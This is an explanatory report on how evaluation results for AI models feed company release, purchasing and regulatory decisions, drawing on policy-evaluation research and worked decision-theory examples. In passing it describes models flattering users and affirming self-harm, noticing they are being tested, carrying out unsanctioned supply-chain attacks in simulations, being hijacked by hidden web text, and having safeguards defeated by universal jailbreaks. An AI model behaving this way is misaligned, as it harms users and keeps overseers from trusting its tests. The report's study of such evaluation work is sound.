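# How AI companies and governments use AI evaluation results, and how evaluations can be designed for their decisions

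## Who tests AI models and who acts on the results

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing, together with an interpretation of the result. The companies that build large models evaluate them before and after release. Government institutes, specialist firms and university researchers also run evaluations. Decision-makers choose what happens to a model, such as the chief executive who releases it or the ministry that buys it. They may consult evaluations, but it is often unclear how much the results affect their decisions.

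The word "evaluation" has no settled meaning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour, defines evaluations as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint testing network run by nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks. It notes that others call that set a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) also found no consensus, with some people meaning only tests of the model and its outputs and others meaning something broader. The broader sense suits a discussion of decisions, because readers given only a score have to guess what it implies.

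### The main kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models cheaply. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, as 322 questions written by virologists about the practical know-how needed for work in a virology laboratory.

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm, and they often resemble the harmful act more closely than written questions can. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished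 the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

That test also illustrates elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and performance was still improving at that limit, so the model would have looked weaker with a lower one. Elicitation inflates the score if testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later report, which is why the International Network tells evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report on another.

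Other tests concern what a model does when nobody has asked for it. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software that the victim trusts.)

A human uplift study measures how much access to a model improves people's performance by comparing a group that has access with a baseline group that doesn't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from three companies. Four of the 77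 people with models finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. The model group did get further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis done after the fact estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range that included no gain.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a computer-based study with a different result, in which 57 novices became 4.16 times as accurate with the help of models. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ, but an official who had read only one of them would have a very different idea of the danger depending on which it was. Organisations also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND counts any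 gain in human performance from access to AI, whereas OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model version over another.

A threat model connects such studies to harm by describing who could cause what harm with a model and by what steps. The virology questions and the laboratory trial address different steps of the same threat model, in which a novice makes a dangerous virus. The questions test whether the model has the knowledge, and the trial tests whether a beginner can turn advice into working cells. Not every evaluator starts from a threat model. When the International Network's members met AI companies, AISI recorded that it was still an open question whether evaluations should use one.

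In red-teaming, people play the adversary and hunt for weaknesses, changing their approach as they learn. AISI did this for biological misuse with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a red team's failure to find anything does not show that the risk is low. When red teams do find something, their reports rarely establish a baseline of what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026).

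Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to defeat a model's protections. AISI compared two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, and found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. But it also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so even the improved safeguards did not hold against experts.

Some studies examine how people use models after release. AISI, for instance, analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to learn what work the agents do. Such studies can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. Bengio and colleagues cite one covering more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

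### Who runs the tests and who decides

Company teams do much of the testing. They have the fullest access to the model and an obvious stake in the result. Governments test models through AISI in Britain, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, and their counterparts in the International Network. AISI has no power to approve or ban a model. It passes its findings to developers, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains, and depends on them for access. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month. Academics and outside evaluators such as Apollo Research generally have less access than company teams or government institutes.

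The people who act on results are a more scattered group, and they face quite different choices.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What a test could help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Train further or stop | Company leaders | Whether the next model may have abilities that the company cannot yet contain |
| Release | Company leaders, often on a safety committee's advice | Whether release adds to dangers that already exist |
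| Release to some users only | Company leaders | Which abilities are too risky for the general public |
| Add safeguards | Company leaders and safety teams | How long the present safeguards withstand an expert |
| Withdraw | Company leaders, or a regulator with the legal power | Whether real use is more harmful than earlier tests suggested |
| Buy | Firms, ministries, purchasing offices | Whether the model does the buyer's own work reliably |
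| Legislate | Ministers and legislators | Which models or abilities call for legal duties |

Purchasers also use evaluation results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. NIST has also announced an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation when the federal government buys AI. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes gains little from knowing how the model performs against a simulated corporate network, but that may be the model's best-publicised result.

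### One result on its way to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a company has built a model and must decide within a month whether to release it to the public. Its safety framework, the published policy that ties levels of ability to precautions, contains a capability threshold. If the model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, the company will add safeguards before release. The threat model is an untrained person who breaks into a hospital's computers with the model's help.

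The chief executive wants to know whether releasing the model would make such attacks more likely. The test designers cannot measure that directly, so they build 60 small simulated networks and let the model attack them on its own. The question has already become narrower at this first hand-over, because the test doesn't involve hospitals or people.

The designers pass the tasks to the engineers who run them. The engineers take that week's version of the model and spend two days trying to elicit its best performance. Their colleagues keep training the model in the meantime, so the version that launches will differ from the one tested. For example, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, up from 3 for the earlier version. With only ten attempts, luck may explain part of the rise, but the newer version also completed a second simulation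 that no earlier model had completed.

In the invented case, the model solves 33 of the 60 tasks, and an analyst summarizes the logs as a 55% success rate. That figure leaves out refusals and statistical uncertainty. The model refused to try eight of the 27 tasks it failed, so it solved 63% of the 52 tasks it attempted. With only 60 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 67%, which includes the threshold.

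The evaluators put both facts in their written report. This follows the advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, which asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the model version, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest, and to withhold dangerous details from the public. Real reports have often included less. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 comparison by the research group FAR.AI, found that Anthropic had reported results for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models only without safeguards, while Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with them, so readers could not sensibly compare the two companies' results.

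Next, someone condenses the report into a page for the safety committee, with the result given as "55%, below the threshold of 60%." The committee tells the chief executive that the model passed. The company releases the model and publishes a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. A hospital's purchasing officer reads in the card that the model scored below the company's hacking threshold and assumes it is safe to use with patient data, which no one had tested.

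Nobody in this chain lied or was unusually careless. The evaluators also lacked information from the chief executive, who was torn between a public release and a release to vetted customers but never told them. They might have designed a different test if they had known.

### Two gaps with one name

People in the field usually use "evaluation gap" to mean a shortage of adequate tests. The phrase became common with Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (November 2024), which argued that safety frameworks and laws were coming to rely on tests that did not exist or were not good enough. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attached extra duties to models with "high impact capabilities" before anyone had specified which capabilities those were. Existing tests covered only a few of the many possible scenarios. Building good tests took a small team months, and mistakes were common. Many problems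 in a widely used set of 2,294 programming problems, for instance, were unclear or impossible to solve. Testers also had no principled way to measure how hard they had tried to elicit an ability. Apollo called for more money and people to build tests and develop the science behind them.

That shortage persists in a changed form. Apollo Research (2026) worries about models that notice a test and behave well while it lasts, and wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to counter this. In October, Daws (2026) reported new technical guidance from AISI on gaps in how companies evaluate their most capable models. Some writers, including Bengio and colleagues, use "evaluation gap" to mean the difference between test scores and real-world behaviour, as does *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

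The second gap is between the tests that exist and the decisions they should inform. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) suggests that existing practice heavily shapes what evaluators choose to measure, and that those choices may not match what decision-makers need to know. In its 2024 post, Apollo said it had struggled to turn its results on OpenAI's o1-preview model into concrete recommendations for the developer, for three reasons. Better testing could fix two of them, thin evidence and doubts about elicitation. The third was the lack of clear thresholds. Setting thresholds means deciding what level of ability would call for what action, and evaluators can advise on that decision but usually have no authority to make it.

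Better tests may not close the second gap. If the invented company had 600 tasks and flawless elicitation, the interval around its score would shrink to about four points on either side. But the test would still cover a model working alone against toy networks, and it would not help the chief executive choose between releasing the model to the public and releasing it to the vetted customers.

Two real studies show why an evaluation's baseline should fit the decision it informs. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which ended in August 2025 and was published in February 2026, was large and careful. But it compared access to several companies' models with access to none, so it could not settle what any one company should do with its next model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a far weaker study, a small trial that compared a pre-launch version of the company's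 model Beam with a rival's model, Kimi K3. The trial covered one pathogen and produced no statistically significant result. Its baseline still fitted the company's decision, because the company needed to judge whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models like Kimi K3. The company used the study as one input to its assessment of that risk. It is debatable whether it should have relied on the study, because with so few participants and one marked outlier, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

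## What counts as using an evaluation

Reflection called its small Beam trial one input to its risk assessment. A company could say that of almost any test, whether or not the result affected what the company did. Researchers who study government programmes, such as welfare payments and school reforms, faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. They developed a vocabulary for it, and some have since measured how often results change what governments do.

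### Kinds of use

Carol Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) describes seven ways of understanding how policymakers use research. Writers on evaluation now mostly distinguish three kinds of use.

Instrumental use means a result changes a specific decision. Suppose a company plans to let its new model browse the web unsupervised. A test shows that hidden text on web pages hijacks the model in one out of five attempts, so the company releases the model with browsing turned off.

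Conceptual use means that a result changes how people understand a problem without settling a specific decision. For example, a ministry official might think of AI-assisted fraud as better-written emails until she reads about a test in which one model kept up forty phone conversations at once. After that she worries about volume instead, though her ministry changes no rule that year. Weiss called this "enlightenment", and Conaway, who has spent a career connecting research with policy, thinks it is probably far more common than instrumental use.

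Symbolic use means citing a result to justify a decision already made on other grounds. For example, a board chooses an AI supplier because it is the cheapest, then mentions the supplier's excellent safety score in a press release. The score may be accurate and the choice may be good, but the score did not influence the choice. Weiss pointed out in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, that officials always have a motive to do this, because commissioning and citing studies makes them look like good decision-makers.

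The same result can be used in more than one of these ways. If another firm reads the board's press release and switches supplier because of the safety score, the board has used the score symbolically and the other firm has used it instrumentally. Saying that "the evaluation was used" therefore means little without naming who used it and for what decision.

Michael Quinn Patton, an evaluation consultant, added process use, which is the change in people's thinking and behaviour that comes from taking part in an evaluation, whatever its results. In *Discovering Process Use*, he recalled asking former clients what they had done with his findings and repeatedly hearing that going through the process had mattered more. Agreeing on a programme's purpose so that it could be measured sometimes led staff to change the programme before anyone had collected data. Something similar could happen at an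 AI company. While writing a hacking test, a safety team and a product team might discover that they have never agreed whether customers may ask for working attack code, and settle the rule without waiting for the test's results.

Patton's evidence is mostly his own consulting experience, including what clients told the evaluator they had worked with, so it can't show how common process use is. *Process Use as a Usefulism* argues against seeking one standard measure of process use, and notes that some 35 years of research had produced no agreed measure for the use of findings either. Patton also warned that taking part can do harm, because people attend to whatever gets measured and will find a way to produce a number if their jobs depend on it. For example, a team that helps write a refusal test and then trains its model to refuse those prompts and little else has changed its behaviour because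 of the evaluation.

### A test for instrumental use

A fairly sharp test of instrumental use is whether at least one other result that could realistically have come back would have led to a different decision. The other result has to be realistic because nearly any chief executive would halt a release after learning that the model could shut down the national grid. If such far-fetched results counted, almost every evaluation would count as used instrumentally.

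Nobody can observe what would have happened with the other result, so the evidence is always indirect. The evidence might be a rule the company wrote down beforehand, money it had set aside for the other outcome, or its response to an earlier bad score. Some cases are hard to judge even with good evidence. The clearest example is the invented company whose model solved 55% of its hacking tasks, when the threshold for extra safeguards was 60%.

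Suppose the company had always planned to release the model and would have done so without any test, and the 55% score confirms the plan. If a score of 65% would have made it add safeguards, the release still depended on the result, so the company used the evaluation. But if the chief executive had promised customers a launch date, and had released the previous model unchanged after it exceeded its threshold, a different score would probably have changed nothing. Outsiders would see no difference between the two companies. Counting only cancelled launches would therefore understate how much companies use evaluations, while counting every score they cite would overstate it.

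Now suppose the model scores 65%, and the company spends three weeks adding a filter against hacking requests before releasing the model to everyone as planned. The result did not change whether the company released the model, but it did change when, and with what protection. Whether the result counts as used depends on how narrowly one describes the decision. If the company had spent those three weeks waiting for its committee to meet, the result would still have changed the release date, so it would pass the test on that narrow description, even though it would have done nothing for the hospital that the threshold was supposed to protect.

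A result may also never reach the person who decides. In the invented case, the chief executive never heard about the model's refusals. The chief executive would have heard the same thing if the model had refused 20 tasks instead of eight and still solved 33, so the number of refusals played no part in the release. An engineer who read the full report and repaired a flaw would still have used the report, but in a decision of her own. The chief executive can also learn a result by hearing nothing. If the safety team contacts the chief executive only when a model exceeds the threshold, hearing nothing means that it didn't, and the release depends on a score that the chief executive never saw.

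The most suspicious case is a threshold that the company sets after it knows the score. Suppose it had no threshold, saw a score of 55%, and then wrote 60% into its safety framework. If it would have written 70% after seeing 65%, it was going to release the model anyway and the threshold is symbolic. But the executives may have had an unwritten limit that would have stopped the release at 90%. In that case the release did depend on the result, and the company merely published a threshold that differs from its real limit. A company may also set a threshold late because nobody knows what a score on a new test means until a few models have taken it. If it learns the scale from one model and holds the next one to a fixed threshold, it has made conceptual use of the first result and has made instrumental use of the next one possible.

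### When there is no single decision

The test assumes that somebody makes a decision at some point, and Weiss doubted that this was the normal case. By 1987, evaluators had long been told to find the key decision-maker, answer that person's questions, and report early and briefly. Weiss had seen this work in fairly small programmes where people's interests didn't diverge much, but seldom elsewhere. In large programmes, several groups bargain over what happens, and whichever side a study favours uses it to argue its case. No study answers everything that officials have to worry about, such as cost and who will object. Officials also find it hard to say what information would help them. When Weiss asked people in schools what they needed for a decision about training or organisation, they usually named student test scores, which might have nothing to do with the decision.

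She argues that many decisions "accrete". Small steps in different offices close off options until a course of action has taken shape, and it looks like a decision only in retrospect. At an AI company, for example, one department might rent computing power for the launch month, another might promise the model to a large customer, and a third might schedule the old model's retirement. The safety committee may then have little left to decide when it meets.

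Weiss thought that single studies rarely redirected the programmes they examined, but that general ideas from many studies spread through aides, commissions, newspapers and lobby groups until officials took them for granted. As evidence, she pointed to the many references to evaluations in speeches, press releases and committee reports, but these are weaker evidence than they seem because symbolic use would produce them too. She also cited research in which decision-makers said such ideas had influenced them, which is more direct evidence but relies on self-reports.

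Patton (2008), in *Utilization-Focused Evaluation*, proposed judging an evaluation mainly by "intended use by intended users". He and Weiss disagree mainly about whether an evaluator can identify people who have the power to act. This is usually possible for a company's release decision, but many people shape a law, so Weiss's account seems more accurate for legislation.

### What researchers have measured outside AI

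People often complain that governments neglect evaluations. In an OECD working paper, *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues (2025) wrote that officials frequently underuse or sideline the findings. A few economists have measured the problem. Two of their studies in effect apply the counterfactual test to many cases at once, by checking whether good results led to different decisions from bad ones, as they should if decisions depend on results.

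*Program Evaluations and Policy Spending* (Rao, 2024) examines whether evaluation findings are related to later spending on conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families on conditions such as sending their children to school. Rao compared the findings of 128 evaluations of 31 national programmes in 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries, covering 2000 to 2015, with the change in each programme's spending in the year after the findings became available. She found essentially no relationship. The change in spending was about $1.65 million higher after a positive and statistically significant evaluation than after one that found no effect, a difference of less than 1% of the average annual change. She found no stronger relationship for surprising results or for a country's whole body of evidence.

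Spending fell in 35% of the annual observations and more than doubled in 11%, so governments were changing their budgets, apparently for reasons other than the evaluations. The result also held for evaluations carried out with policymakers, so not knowing about the evaluations is not a convincing explanation. However, Rao measured only budgets, so a ministry that kept its budget constant and used an evaluation to redesign the payments would count as unresponsive in her data.

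Better findings did predict higher spending when results appeared within four years of the year the evaluators measured the programme's effect, and the link was strongest when the same party was still in power. This evidence is only suggestive, because Rao tested several characteristics of evaluations and only speed mattered. An evaluation may also arrive quickly because a government already favours the programme. On Think Tanks' *What is the evidence that evaluations inform policy?* (2025) sets her findings beside a theoretical model by Jean-Louis Arcand, in which even a very negative evaluation rarely ends a programme unless officials' belief in it was weak to begin with or the evaluators have a lot of influence.

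Evidence can go unused even when acting on it costs little. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public services. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter, such as one asking residents to pay an overdue fine. The researchers began contacting the city departments in 2021 to ask whether they now used the wording from the trial, and in 27% of cases they did.

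| Trials in which | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The new wording did worse than the comparison | 25% |
| It did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| The effect was in the smallest third | 17% |
| The effect was in the largest third | 38% |
| The city's contact person had since left | 19% |
| The contact person still worked there | 33% |
| The city had not sent such a letter before | 12% |
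| The city already sent such a letter | 67% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt wording that had done worse as wording that had clearly worked. The size of the effect may have mattered somewhat, but with 73 trials the difference between adoption rates of 17% and 38% could be chance. The gap between new and existing letters is far too large to be chance. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to inertia. A city that already sends a letter has the staff and routine for it and only has to change the text, whereas a letter created for the trial stops when the trial ends. The researchers and practitioners the team surveyed predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. Inertia also limited the benefit to the cities, which got about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every wording that worked.

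The most encouraging results come from two experiments in Brazil by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In the first, 764 municipal officials estimated the effect of a programme for young children, and some then saw the result of a real study. On average, officials gave up the equivalent of about $36 from an experimental budget to learn a result and moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. In the second, the researchers invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a convention, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 38% came. Attending raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%, when measured 15 to 24 months later.

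The mayors' experiment addressed a different question from Rao, so the two results don't contradict each other. Mayors in every session heard that the letters work, so the experiment shows the effect of hearing about research, but not whether bad news would have led to a different decision. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation from the same people, without evidence, might have worked as well. The letters were also cheap, and the mayors had the authority to send them. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated a larger effect in cities that already sent similar communications. This fits their own finding, though they note that another explanation is possible.

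### Evaluations built for knowledge and evaluations built for a decision

Perhaps results have so little effect because most evaluators don't aim to inform a particular decision. *Evaluations with impact* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2015), a working paper that the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) published without endorsing, divides evaluations by their main purpose. A knowledge-focused evaluation aims to add to what the world knows about a kind of intervention. A decision-focused evaluation aims to inform a specific decision by one organisation, about a particular place and population, within a set period. The organisation asks for it, and the evaluators produce the most rigorous evidence they can within its deadline and budget. Shah and colleagues stress that most evaluations have some features of both.

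Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices was mainly knowledge-focused, since it tested whether access to AI models helps beginners with laboratory work. If a hospital had two models summarise 200 of its own patient notes a month before its AI contract came up for renewal, the test would be decision-focused, and other hospitals might learn little from it.

Shah and colleagues argue that knowledge-focused evaluations often fail to inform decisions because evaluators' incentives often don't match the needs of the people running a programme, and because results from one setting often don't hold in another. They still recommend knowledge-focused evaluations when the aim is to develop theory or there is good reason to expect a result to hold elsewhere. They draw largely on experience at their own organisation, IDinsight, along with 27 interviews with people from their networks. IDinsight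 is paid to do decision-focused evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

The US city trials seem to count against Shah and colleagues' argument. The trials took place in the cities that would use the results, city staff helped design them, and the changes cost little, which is most of what Shah and colleagues ask for. The cities' later choices still bore little relation to the results. The consultancy's leaders did describe their main goal as measuring what works, which is closer to a knowledge-focused aim and so supports the defenders. But the large gap in adoption between new and existing letters suggests that a well-chosen question isn't enough if nobody has the job of acting on the answer.

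### What could carry over to AI

None of these studies looked at AI companies or AI regulation, so we have to judge whether the same causes apply. Inertia probably does. A company can more easily act on a finding that calls for adjusting a filter it already runs, which is like changing the wording of an existing letter, than on one that calls for a new monitoring team, which is more like the letters that stopped when the trial ended. The forecasters' error also suggests that people who run evaluations may be poor judges of what makes others act on them.

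Formal rules about which results count could also matter in AI. In the On Think Tanks article, a Peruvian civil servant says that international experts produced excellent evaluations of his programmes, but that he couldn't base spending on them because the budget law required him to use evaluations commissioned by the government. Similarly, if an AI company's safety framework names the company's own tests, an outside evaluator could produce excellent results that the company can't base its decisions on.

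Rao's four-year limit should not carry over to AI, because it is the average delay in her sample and companies now replace models within months. The reason for the limit, that a late result describes a situation that no longer exists, applies even more strongly to AI. Her finding of no relationship is also a poor guide to release decisions. She studied the yearly budgets of large, established programmes, whereas a company makes a new decision about each model and may have committed to a threshold in advance, which should make results matter more. However, a company that has spent heavily on a model resembles the officials in Arcand's theory who believe in a programme too strongly for a bad evaluation to change their minds.

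The Brazilian estimate of 10 percentage points is for a cheap and uncontroversial policy. It gives some reason to think that telling the right person about an inexpensive safeguard can work, but provides very little evidence on whether a company would delay a valuable product because of a test.

Conceptual use may depend most on a slow and stable setting, because the ideas Weiss described needed time to spread from many studies into common knowledge. A model's score can be out of date before many officials have heard of it. General lessons, such as that a score depends on how hard the testers tried, last longer. Patton made a similar point about social programmes in 1998, writing that findings have a short "half-life" but that learning to think like an evaluator lasts. If he was right, the faster models change, the more a company stands to gain from having the people who decide on releases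 help plan the tests.

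## When a test result can change a decision

Before running a test, a company can check whether instrumental use is possible by asking what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing every time, the test can't change the decision, however well engineers run it.

Decision theory turns this check into a number called the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to turn out with a test result than without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines it through expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. The value is the expected loss of the best choice without the test, minus the expected loss when the decision-maker makes the best choice after each result. It can't be negative for someone who uses results perfectly, because that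 person can ignore the result and choose as before.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to add safeguards to a model before releasing it. Before testing the model, the company believes there is a 0.1 probability that it is dangerous. This probability is called the prior. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100, in arbitrary units. Adding safeguards causes a loss of 5 and removes the harm. If the company doesn't test the model, its expected loss is 10 without safeguards (0.1 × 100) and 5 with them, so it should add them.

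Now suppose the company can run a test. The test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe models it clears. If the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity is 0.8, 1,000 models like this one would divide as follows.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous models | 90 | 10 |
| 900 safe models | 180 | 720 |

Of the 730 models that test negative, 10 are dangerous, or 1.4%. Releasing one of the 730 without safeguards has an expected loss of 1.4, which is less than the 5 that safeguards cost, so the company should skip safeguards for these models. A third of the models that test positive are dangerous, so it should keep safeguards for those. Over all 1,000 models, the company would spend 1,350 on safeguards and lose 1,000 to the ten dangerous models that the test missed. That comes to 2.35 per model instead of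 5, so the test is worth 2.65 per model. The company shouldn't pay more than that for the test, including the cost of any delay. Even a perfect test would be worth only 4.5 per model, because the company would still have to buy safeguards for the dangerous models.

Suppose instead that poor elicitation lowers the sensitivity to 0.5. The test now misses 50 dangerous models, and 6.5% of the models with a negative result are dangerous. Safeguards are still cheaper after a negative result, so the company adds them whatever the result and the test is worth nothing. The test does provide some information, since a negative result lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 6.5%. But to change the decision, the probability would have to fall below 5%, the point at which safeguards cost as much as the harm they prevent.

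The test has value only if its sensitivity exceeds about 0.62, and each further 0.1 of sensitivity adds 0.95 to that value. An evaluation team that raised the sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.6 would improve the test but give the company no reason to decide differently.

The value of a test also depends on who is deciding. A regulator might count harm to people outside the company and put the cost of releasing a dangerous model at 1,000. It would then want safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 0.5%. Even after a negative result on the strong test, which has a sensitivity of 0.9, the probability of danger is 1.4%. The regulator would therefore want safeguards whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it, although it is worth 2.65 to the company. The test would have value for the regulator only if its sensitivity exceeded about 0.96.

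### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

Evaluators can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it doesn't. Breaking into a simulated network proves that a model can break into that network, but a failed attempt may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers' elicitation was weak.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe this problem mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test has detected. They assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally good all along the scale, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a capability threshold is 1 − e^(−kx), where x is how far the model has gone past the threshold and k is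 the rate at which the tests detect danger. The chance is zero at the threshold. With k = 2, it is 63% half a unit past the threshold and 86% a full unit past, so evaluators tend to notice a crossing late. Bova and colleagues expect these detection rates will usually be hard to measure for real tests.

Some of the best evidence on missed abilities comes from AISI's hacking tests, where each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain took more tokens than the last. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that a task that takes a human expert an hour takes a model millions of tokens, and one that takes a week takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks. On a set of medical tasks, however,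 models stopped improving within the standard budget. Extra tokens helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running code. Failure on a test with a small token budget is therefore weaker evidence of inability in hacking than in medicine.

Tests have missed real problems. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a document with more than 100 contributors, that OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch how much its model GPT-4o flattered users in April 2025. The model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. They also cite Apollo Research's tests of Claude 4.6. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned it was. They think tests can't yet rule out any given harmful ability.

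It is also hard to show that an ability would lead to harm. After a positive result on the strong test, the probability of danger is still only a third. Anthropic (2026) described a similar problem when it published the third version of its safety framework. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the models pose little risk. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence of high risk either, and Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

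Whether a company needs a test that can rule danger in or one that can rule it out depends on what it would do without a test. The company in the example would add safeguards, so only a result that rules danger out can change its decision. A test that never gives a false alarm but misses half of all dangerous models would therefore be worth nothing to it. A positive result would prove that the model is dangerous, but the company would add safeguards anyway. A negative result would leave a 5.3% probability of danger, which is still too high to skip them. If the company's prior were 2%, it would release the model without safeguards if it had no test. The same test would then be worth 0.95, because a positive result would make the company add safeguards. As models become more capable, companies have more reason to start from the higher prior, where they need tests that rule danger out.

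### Acting on "cannot rule out"

A company can justify safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. In the example, a probability above 5% is enough, even if the model is probably safe. When a company says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, it may mean only that the probability is still too high to ignore. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls restricting access "a rational hedge" when a developer can't put an upper limit on what others will get a model to do, and concedes that this point weakens its own argument.

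How a company should respond to such a finding depends on the cost of the response. One safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) requires only deeper testing when preliminary tests can't rule out a hazardous ability. A company may also go further. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in some internal work on its model Astra. In the worked example, safeguards cost 5 and are justified when the probability of danger is above 5%. If the only precaution were to cancel the release, at a cost of 40, the probability would have to exceed 40%, and even a positive result on the strong test wouldn't raise it that far.

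Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. It added safeguards as a precaution and considered the cost reasonable. But it found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act too.

Acting without proof also wastes money. In the example, nine out of ten models given safeguards without a test didn't need them. But waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting a real risk, a tradeoff that the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma", as Casper and colleagues explain. If no available test could lower the probability enough, a company that acts whenever it "cannot rule out" a risk will act whatever the result, so the test has no instrumental use.

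### Unknown priors and disputed losses

The example assumes a prior of 0.1, but a real company has no collection of 1,000 similar models in which to count the dangerous ones. Doctors have a related problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Pauker and Kassirer devised a way to calculate the range of priors within which a test result can change that decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas. If the prior is below the range, disease is too unlikely to justify treatment even after a positive result, and if the prior is above it, treatment is justified even after a negative one. The formulas give these ranges for the AI example.

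| Test | Decision-maker | Priors for which the result can change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.9 | Company | 1.2% to 30% |
| Sensitivity 0.5 | Company | 2.1% to 7.8% |
| Sensitivity 0.9 | Regulator | 0.11% to 3.9% |

The company therefore needs only a rough prior. An executive who thinks the probability of danger is 3% and one who thinks it is 25% should both want the strong test. But they also need to know how accurate the test is, which is harder to determine in AI than in medicine. Researchers can compare a rapid tuberculosis test with a laboratory culture of the bacteria, and de Rooij and colleagues report sensitivities of 73% to 91% for newer tests measured this way. No one has a collection of AI models already known to be dangerous in the relevant way, so evaluators have to rely largely on judgment to estimate an evaluation's sensitivity.

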